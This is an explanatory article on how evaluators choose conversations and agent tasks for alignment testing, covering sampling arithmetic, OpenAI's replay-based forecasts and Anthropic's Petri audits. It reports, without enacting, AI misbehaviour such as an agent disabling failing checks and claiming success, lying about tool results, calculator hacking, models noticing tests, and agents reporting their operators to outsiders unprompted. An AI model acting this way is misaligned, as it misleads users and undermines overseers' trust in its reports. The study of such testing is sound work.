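# How evaluators choose which conversations and agent tasks to test for alignment

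## What is a test context, and why can only a few be tested?

An alignment test checks whether an AI model behaves as its developers and users intend. Evaluators put the model in a situation, record what it does, and look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as making a false report or deleting a file. The result depends on the situation as well as the model. For example, a model that admits its mistakes in a short chat may cover them up late in a long programming job. Even the largest test programme can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible situations, so evaluators have to choose which ones to test.

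### One moment in a coding session

Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to move a company's billing records to a new database. The agent has write access to the company's shared code. The developer's recent messages have been short and irritable, and the latest, the 40th, asks only whether the job is done. Two of the automatic checks on the billing code still fail. The agent can report the failures, or it can switch off the two checks and announce that everything passes.

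The *context* is everything the model has received before it acts: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), the conversation so far, the user's manner and latest message, the tools and their permissions, the files and the task. The *trajectory* is the record of every message, tool call and result in the session. Trajectories get long quickly. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, each user message led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. At that average, the billing agent would have taken about 400 actions by now.

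The *target model* is the model under test. To find out what it would do at message 40, evaluators can take the trajectory up to that message, hold it fixed, and let the target model produce what comes next, without replaying the whole session. The fixed part is called a *prefix*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply.

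When no suitable recording exists, a second model, called the *auditor*, can build the situation by playing the user and the environment. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation of a widely used open-source auditing tool, describes the procedure. The evaluator writes a seed scenario, which can be as short as a paragraph. The auditor uses it to invent a user, draft a system prompt, fake the results of tool calls and hold a many-turn conversation with the target model. For the billing case, the seed might mention the migration, the failing checks and the developer's temper, and leave the rest to the auditor. Petri began at Anthropic, which has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

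A *judge* then decides whether the behaviour occurred, so any failure rate in this field is the share of cases in which a judge decided that it did. The judge may be a person but is usually another model with written instructions. The research organisation Transluce built two judges for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. One looked for "overselling", meaning reports of success that the evidence in the session did not support. The judge model, Claude Opus 5, had to list the agent's claims, look for the matching tool output, and decide whether a reasonable user would be misled. During development, a different model argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers rewrote the instructions where the two models disagreed.

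The last term, *sampling frame*, means the actual collection from which evaluators draw contexts, and it always leaves something out. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. It covers only developers who chose to install a particular logging tool and publish the logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. It has no private company code. It also lacks sessions whose output the developer threw away entirely, because the tool saves a log only when some work goes into the codebase. If the billing developer gave up at message 41 and threw away all the output, an evaluator drawing from SWE-chat would never see the session.

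### How fast the space grows

Evaluators can't test every context because there are too many. A rough description of the billing moment needs at least six features, and even if each had only five possible values, there would be at least 15,625 combinations.

| Feature | Five values |
|---|---|
| User messages so far | 1, 5, 15, 40, 100 |
| User's manner | patient, impatient, vague, fussy, changeable |
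| Permissions | read files, edit files, run commands, change shared code, change live systems |
| Task | explain code, fix a bug, add a feature, migrate data, release software |
| System prompt | none, brief, long, strict, self-contradictory |
| State of the work | all checks pass, a few fail, most fail, no checks exist, a tool is broken |

Six features with five values each give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625 combinations, not counting differences in dialogue or code. A seventh feature raises the count to 78,125. Five values per feature is also very coarse. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found more than 45 different tools in use in GitHub Copilot's coding agent. If an evaluator could switch each of 45 tools on or off separately, the tools alone would give about 35 trillion setups.

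Petri's default audit has a little over 170 seeds. Even if every seed fell in a different cell of the table, a full run would cover about 1% of the cells. The default audit also stops after 30 turns, so it would end before the billing developer's fortieth message unless the evaluator raised the limit.

Even a single context has to be tested repeatedly to estimate how often a model fails in it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that the small open model Gemma-3N-E4B-it gave unsafe responses in about 5.5% of runs on a fixed set of prompts, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Estimates of the failure rate started near zero with only a few runs per prompt and stabilised only with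 more runs.

A model's weights alone do not determine how it behaves. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) writes behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the surrounding software and instructions, and C the users, the kind of work and the human oversight. In the paper's example, two medical advice products run on the same weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before answering. A test that holds S and C fixed measures the model's behaviour only in that one setup.

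Some parts of the table get more real use than others, which helps a little. Liu and colleagues analysed a sample of 13.5 million Copilot sessions from one week of June 2026. The median session had 3 user turns (a turn is one user message plus everything the agent does in response), and nine in ten sessions had no more than 15. Sessions of 40 turns are unusual, but if one in a hundred got that far, the sample would still contain 135,000 of them. Dissatisfied users are common in sessions of any length. In the SWE-chat sessions that ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts.

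### Three questions for a set of tests

Evaluators can run only a few tests, and which ones they should choose depends on what they want to learn. They may want to know how often a behaviour occurs in use, whether it can occur at all, or in which contexts it occurs. A set of tests well suited to one of these questions can be nearly useless for the others.

How often a model misbehaves in use depends on the *deployment distribution*, which is how frequently each kind of context occurs once people are using the model. To estimate that rate, evaluators need tests that resemble real use and include each kind of context, even uneventful sessions, in the same proportions.

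An evaluator who instead wants to know whether the agent would ever switch off the failing checks can look for the version of the billing session most likely to provoke this, however rare that version is. One reproduced failure shows that the agent would. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean result, by contrast, barely changes the odds that a model can fail, because when failures are rare, a model that can fail is almost as likely to give a clean result as one that cannot. But a reproduced failure doesn't show how often the agent would fail. A failure that took a thousand attempts to provoke might happen daily in use or never.

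To learn which contexts a behaviour occurs in, evaluators have to run enough tests in each context to compare them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, extracted 16,118 episodes from real sessions in which a developer had visibly objected to what the agent did. The agent had breached an explicit instruction in 49% of the episodes from the command line and 32% of those from code editors. Faulty code was involved in 8% of the command-line episodes and 23% of the editor episodes. These are shares of the complaints, so they do not show which setting has more trouble overall, but an evaluator who tested only in the editor would get the wrong idea of what goes wrong.

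A formula connects how often with where. Divide contexts into groups, and let w be a group's share of use and p the failure rate inside it. The *prevalence* of the behaviour, its rate across all use, is the sum over the groups:

prevalence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here is the sum with invented numbers for the coding agent.

| Group of sessions | Share of use | Failures per 100,000 in the group | Contribution to prevalence, per 100,000 |
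|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |
| Long, going well | 9.9% | 100 | 9.9 |
| Long, impatient user, failing checks | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| All use | 100% | | 23.9 |

The prevalence is about 24 failures per 100,000 sessions. The highest failure rate in any group is roughly 200 times that, at 5,000 per 100,000, or one session in twenty. Either number can change without the other. If the agent's developer halved the failure rate in the two larger groups, prevalence would fall to about 14 per 100,000, but the billing developer would still see failures in one session in twenty. Prevalence is probably the more useful number for a nuisance such as a clumsy explanation. But if the failure is the destruction of a customer database, a rate of one in twenty is alarming however few sessions belong to the group.

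Unlike prevalence, the highest rate depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. A group's rate is an average over its members, so splitting a group can raise the highest rate or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. A statement about the "worst group" therefore means little unless the evaluator says what the groups are.

### What a run of clean tests can show

Often the tests turn up no failures at all. It would be wrong to conclude that the failure rate is zero, and one piece of arithmetic gives the right conclusion. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Take as an upper limit the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

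(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The limit is a 95% upper limit because, if the true rate were any higher, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The rule has long been used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event. Kaur applies the exact form to AI tests and gets an upper limit of 0.57% when 520 prompts produce no harmful answers.

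If 100,000 tests produce no failures, the limit on the failure rate is 3 per 100,000. At that rate per turn, the one-week Copilot sample of 95.1 million turns would have contained about 2,850 failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a rarer failure, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. The chance of missing it is about 90%, and a million tests without a failure would give a limit of 3 per million, thirty times the true rate.

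The limit for a small group is much looser than the limit for the whole. If evaluators draw 100,000 tests in proportion to use from the invented population above, only about 100 of them will be long sessions with an impatient user and failing checks. If all 100,000 are clean, the limit for that group is 3%, a thousand times looser than the overall limit. To get a limit of 1% for each of the 15,625 combinations in the earlier table, an evaluator would need 300 clean tests of each, or nearly 4.7 million in total.

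The rule assumes that tests are independent, but they often come in families. Ten turns from one session share a user, a codebase and the agent's earlier mistakes. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per family and ρ is the correlation within it. For 10,000 sessions with ten turns each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 100,000 tests then carry about as much information as 53,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 6 per 100,000. Kaur treats this as a rough guide. By the same reasoning, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one test.

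The other condition, which restricts evaluators' claims about coverage more, is that the limit holds only for the distribution they sampled. As Kaur shows, a clean result on one distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another unless there is some further reason to think the two are alike. If all 100,000 tests stop at turn 15, the failure rate at turn 40 could be anything up to 100%.

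Results can differ widely between populations. Transluce used the same judge to look for overselling in SWE-chat sessions and in its own staff's coding sessions, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 staff sessions. The two sets differ in their users and projects, and perhaps in their mix of models, so the gap has no single known cause. An evaluator who sampled only the staff sessions would have underestimated the SWE-chat rate by a factor of about eighteen.

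## How well does a sample of past conversations predict behaviour after release?

A developer about to release a model usually has an older one in use and records of what people ask it. The developer can run the new model on those recorded conversations, count how often it misbehaves, and use the result to forecast its behaviour after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced this method in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation, and Williams and colleagues give the full account. Three of the same researchers had published a post in December 2025 on "production evaluations", meaning tests built from real traffic. The 2026 study uses a slightly refined version of that post's list of misaligned behaviours.

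Most of the forecasts came within a factor of two of the rate OpenAI later measured. They also predicted the direction of large changes better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. But overall they were no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The team randomly draws user turns from recent traffic, with every eligible turn equally likely to be chosen, and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen turn. Long conversations therefore count for more than short ones. If nine conversations have 2 user turns each and a tenth has 42, the tenth supplies 42 of the 60 turns, or on average 70% of the sample. The resulting rates are per turn, and a user who has a long conversation runs the risk many times.

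The new model then writes the next reply, in a setup meant to match the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list, and the team adds any important ones. For each kind on the list, the team writes instructions for a judge model and doesn't change them afterwards. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge uses these instructions to check a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the share flagged with the forecast.

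If the judge were not frozen, a stricter judge after release could make the model seem to have got worse. But the forecast only predicts the judge's verdicts. If the judge misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly even though the model lies twice as often as the judge reports.

The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation. If evaluators replayed the billing session at message 40, the new model would start from 39 rounds of the old model's work, so they could not tell whether it would have got into the same trouble itself. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

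A replay also stops before the user can react, and some failures show up only in the reaction. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), judge models searched real ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, the user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether that meant a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake came to light when the user ran the macro and complained about the lost data. A judge that saw the conversation only up to ChatGPT's reply would have had to spot the problem from the code and the ambiguous request.

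### The forecasts and what OpenAI compared them with

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. Each forecast required conversations from an earlier model, so the study could make forecasts only for the last three. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the outcomes.

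The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

One rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI already used in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It consists of real prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models, and it covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Failure rates on such prompts are far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence, for example, but only about 14 in every 100,000 real turns. To turn test scores into forecasts, the team fitted a line for each category:

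log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

Each line had only three points to fit, one for each earlier model. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4.

The other baseline prediction was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It takes no extra work, since it uses only measurements of the old model.

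### Which way the rates moved

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about whether a problem will get better or worse. Across the three releases and nine shared categories, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose by about two thirds.

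The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts is less impressive than it first appears. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism, where none of the models failed any of the test prompts. The test scores stayed at zero and so predicted no direction of change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. A test that every model passes cannot show a change, which is a real weakness, but a different one from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Nine of the original 13 cases also come from the two retrospective forecasts. When small changes are counted too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

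### How close the rates came

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 turns would be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, all per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
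| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The forecast was within a factor of two of the actual rate in 15 of the 20 categories, compared with 13 when assuming no change.

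Across all three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of accuracy because some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that roughly preserves their order will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of roughly 0.87 whether the forecast comes from the simulation or from GPT-5.2's old rates.

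The registered tests scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. If p is the forecast rate and q the observed rate, the score per turn is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. On this score the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p ≈ 0.66, where a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for evidence of an advantage). Common behaviours dominate the average. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and gained most on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts it would have won overall, and without lying about tools it would have lost by more than twice as much. One release is too little to settle which method is better.

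Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. It's fair to care more about the large changes, but selecting categories this way biases the comparison, because it guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change that much.

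The comparison with difficult prompts has a different problem, which is that the team changed the forecasts on both sides after GPT-5.4 came out. It registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Once it had seen the outcomes, it found two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts. One was a calculation error for the difficult prompts, and fixing it made them a stronger rival. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation scored better, with the p-value for the average score.

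| Forecasts | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected after outcomes seen | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-value for the final result against the difficult prompts is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team changed the analysis after seeing the data and says the result should not count as confirmation. Only the first row shows the forecasts OpenAI had when it released the model, and those did not clearly beat either rival.

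### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, OpenAI's term for when the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation and behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

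The method did well for GPT-5.1. When the team later replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found calculator hacking, so a replay before release would have exposed it. GPT-5's conversations did not have to contain the behaviour, because ordinary requests were enough to bring it out in GPT-5.1. This is only one success, though, and the behaviour was fairly common. When the team searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of failure, it found none above roughly 3 per 100,000, the rate it had set as its limit of detection.

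The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate actually rose. Bad luck in sampling can't explain this. The GPT-5.2 sample held about 200,000 conversations, so replaying one turn from each should have produced about 70 cases at the true rate, while the forecast corresponds to about three.

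To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4 itself. In that replay the model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate must come from the test environment (or from chance). The total error then splits into two factors:

forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ self-replay) × (self-replay ÷ actual)

The first factor is the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's, and the second is the effect of an unfaithful environment. These effects can partly cancel. Suppose the forecast is 30, the self-replay gives 20 and the actual rate is 40. Using GPT-5.2's conversations raises the forecast 1.5-fold and the environment halves it, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

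The largest errors came mostly from the environment. According to Williams and colleagues, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. The environment alone must therefore have suppressed calculator hacking at least eightfold. The team suspects the main cause was a slight difference between how its test system and the live product generated replies, and has since fixed it. A harder problem remains for behaviour that involves tools, because a web search or a file may not return today what it returned during the original conversation. OpenAI has experimented with simulated tools for coding agents to get around this.

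Changes in traffic mattered less here, but these were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. New tools or a much more capable model could change what people ask for far more, and the team warns against treating its results as evidence about such jumps. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of the weekly variation. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 measurements began on 12 March, so even the newest conversations were about six weeks old by then. The team now thinks using only the latest traffic would probably have worked better.

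### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI reports that this recognition has already affected the results of alignment tests on current models. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote the user messages.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 on three measures. A separate copy of the model classified each whole trajectory as real use or a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, OpenAI's term for any reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen.

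| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included public and private benchmarks for both alignment and ability. Obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py, seem to have made them recognisable as tests. When the classifier mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

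These figures are strong evidence that ordinary test sets look artificial and that replayed chats don't. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own traffic, so every earlier reply was in its own style. A new model has to continue from replies that a different model wrote, and it might notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed trajectories, and that of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The simulated tools, the unfamiliar earlier replies and the models' own habits could each have contributed to the gap.

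Because the original traffic came from a mixture of models, OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which a judge model saw the real and replayed trajectories side by side. The judge mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In this replay, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Test awareness stated in the models' reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's better score, though unstated awareness still could.

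### The conversations that were left out

OpenAI's sampling frame held only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving its models. The company then excluded:

- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that users don't want to keep
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies
- the API, through which other firms build products on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
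- traffic from OpenAI's own employees
- any conversation with a file attached, because the processing system could not handle them

The main forecasts cover consumer chat in which the user typed or pasted everything. They leave out conversations in which someone uploads a contract and asks for a summary, as well as a company's customer-service bot that runs on the API and the billing session. People who choose a temporary chat may well bring more sensitive subjects than other users do. Williams and colleagues accept that their rates mainly describe this filtered traffic. Comparing the forecasts with real outcomes cannot reveal any bias from the filtering, because the team filtered the real traffic in the same way.

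Sample size also limits the method. OpenAI says that, as tested, it can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Can outsiders do the same with public chats?

Independent evaluators can't see OpenAI's traffic. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only OpenAI could compare forecasts from WildChat with its private measurements.

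Williams and colleagues took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had newer models rewrite the last reply in each. Averaged over GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the resulting predictions of behaviour after release were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private traffic. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. WildChat was less useful for ranking models. Predictions of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

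In the companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which covers five models, 95% of individual forecasts fell within a factor of about eleven of the actual rate, above or below. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a behaviour that happens once in a thousand turns from one that happens once in a hundred thousand, but not to detect a 30% rise in a behaviour's rate.

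The forecasts were much worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents:

- claiming to have finished work that isn't finished
- promising to carry on working in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- concealing uncertainty
- calculator hacking

Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest, probably because WildChat contains very little of the kind of use that produces such failures, such as long jobs with many tools, where a model can lie about the results. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% were only a greeting.

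The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with another in the same post. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, the lowest possible, so an average error 37 times larger would have to be at least 37. Yet the post gives an average of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories together, and these six make up most of them. Sheahan and Carroll call the figure of 37 "raw", which probably means it lacks the small correction that the team applied elsewhere to keep counts near zero from producing enormous ratios. If so, one or two very rare behaviours could account for most of it. The six categories also did significantly worse on a separate score that allows for small counts, so the weakness is real even if its size is uncertain. One exception is GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which WildChat reproduced at close to the real rate, presumably because a short question that calls for some arithmetic is enough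 to trigger it.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the judge used to detect deception. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one might expect when a model leaves its uncertainty out of its response.

All of this evidence concerns OpenAI's models. WildChat also consists of conversations with them, so it may work less well for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll also tested models from several laboratories on WildChat and got a ranking close to that of the auditing tool Petri, but they had no private traffic from the other companies to check the rates against. They ask developers to publish newer collections that include tool use, and to validate them against private data. The coding sessions in SWE-chat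 might be a starting point for agents, although they would need the same validation.

### Later use in system cards

OpenAI included experimental forecasts in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and made them a regular part of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). This time the company replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two replays. If an unrealistic replay environment halves the rate of some behaviour for both models, the ratio between the two rates is still correct. The comparison fails if the environment affects one model more than the other, which can happen when only one of them has a habit that depends on tools.

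The replays showed no clear change in most categories. Four changes passed a significance test at the 10% level. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall about 40%. It also forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. OpenAI did not adjust the test for the number of comparisons, so up to one category in ten will pass by chance.

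The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, which is more reassuring than it would have been in March because the simulation had since improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, though several of the latter errors were too large to be due to chance. These figures include only error from the simulated environment, while a real forecast also has error from changes in traffic after release.

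OpenAI's improvements since the GPT-5.5 card had changed the simulation so much that the company could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, so those forecasts went unchecked. It said it would prioritise such checks in future cards. The GPT-6 Astra card, two months later, includes the replay of internal coding tasks but no forecasts for ChatGPT traffic.

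## What does a search for bad contexts find, and would ordinary users meet it?

Replayed conversations show how a new model handles requests people have already made to an older one. If a failure needs an unusual combination of tools, instructions and temptation, even 200,000 replayed chats may not contain it, so evaluators have to search for it. In a *worst-case search*, they choose contexts because they expect bad behaviour there, and they often adapt each attempt to the results of the last. These searches find many failures, but it is much harder to tell whether an ordinary user would ever encounter one.

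### How a search with Petri works

Petri's auditor starts from a seed scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools. It can also rewind the conversation to an earlier point or write the start of the target model's reply, which is called prefilling. Meridian Labs now leaves prefilling off by default because many leading models no longer support it.

For the billing session, the auditor might invent a tool for running the automatic checks. When the target model calls it, nothing runs, and the auditor writes a result in which two checks fail. If the target model reports the failures honestly, the auditor can rewind a few messages and try again with an angrier developer or a closer deadline. The target model has no memory of the abandoned branch, so it always sees one continuous conversation.

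The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as flattery, and cites particular messages for each score. Researchers read the worst transcripts themselves. Anthropic says it has gotten the most value from Petri by combining the scores with careful reading.

Rewinding makes the search much more powerful but also makes its success rate much harder to interpret. In Anthropic's internal version, one session can contain dozens of separate conversations. If a model misbehaves in 5% of attempts at some situation, an auditor that tries 20 independent branches has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real chance is probably higher, since the auditor learns from each refusal. The share of sessions with a failure therefore depends on how many branches the auditor tries as well as on how the target model behaves, and estimating a failure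 rate for real use from it requires further statistics.

In Anthropic's early work on whistleblowing, a search found that several models, working as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report the company's wrongdoing to outsiders when nobody had asked them to. Some tried it even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic considers unprompted reporting inappropriate for current models, which often see only part of a situation and misread what they do see.

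The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the system prompt's permission to act independently generally reduced the behaviour most, with GPT-5's average score falling from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The behaviour also became less common when the company's leaders were not involved or the wrongdoing was less serious. These tests are more useful than the original transcripts for judging the risk to ordinary users, because they identify the features a real context would need to have. A company that gives an agent wide access to its files and tells it to use its own judgement has already created most of those features.

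### From 111 scenarios to about 2,000

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 seeds and tried it on 14 models from several companies. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 in January, for a total of 181. Each target model went through all 181 twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor and once with GPT-5.1, and three judges from three companies scored every transcript. The default set has since shrunk to a little over 170 seeds.

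Version 3.0 of Petri separated the auditor from the target model so that researchers can modify either one alone, and connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that tests a single chosen behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish runs the target model with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would trust the results. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research.

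Anthropic uses a much larger audit of the same design for its own releases. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, reports about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions for Claude Mythos Preview. By September 2026, the audit had grown to about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 sessions for Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports roughly 2,000 scenarios for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released later that month.

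The larger audit also relies less on invented material. In the main runs for Mythos 5.1, the auditor could give the target model real tools on isolated computers, including the software behind Claude Code. Some sessions started from copies of real work at Anthropic. In some scenarios, the auditor was told to explore what might have happened next in real sessions where a model had been reckless.

Both audits with published session counts ran about two sessions per scenario. If a scenario produces a failure in one session out of ten, there is an 81% chance that two sessions will show no failure. An audit of 2,100 scenarios can reveal that some of them produce failures, but two sessions without a failure are weak evidence that a particular scenario is safe.

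### Who writes the scenarios

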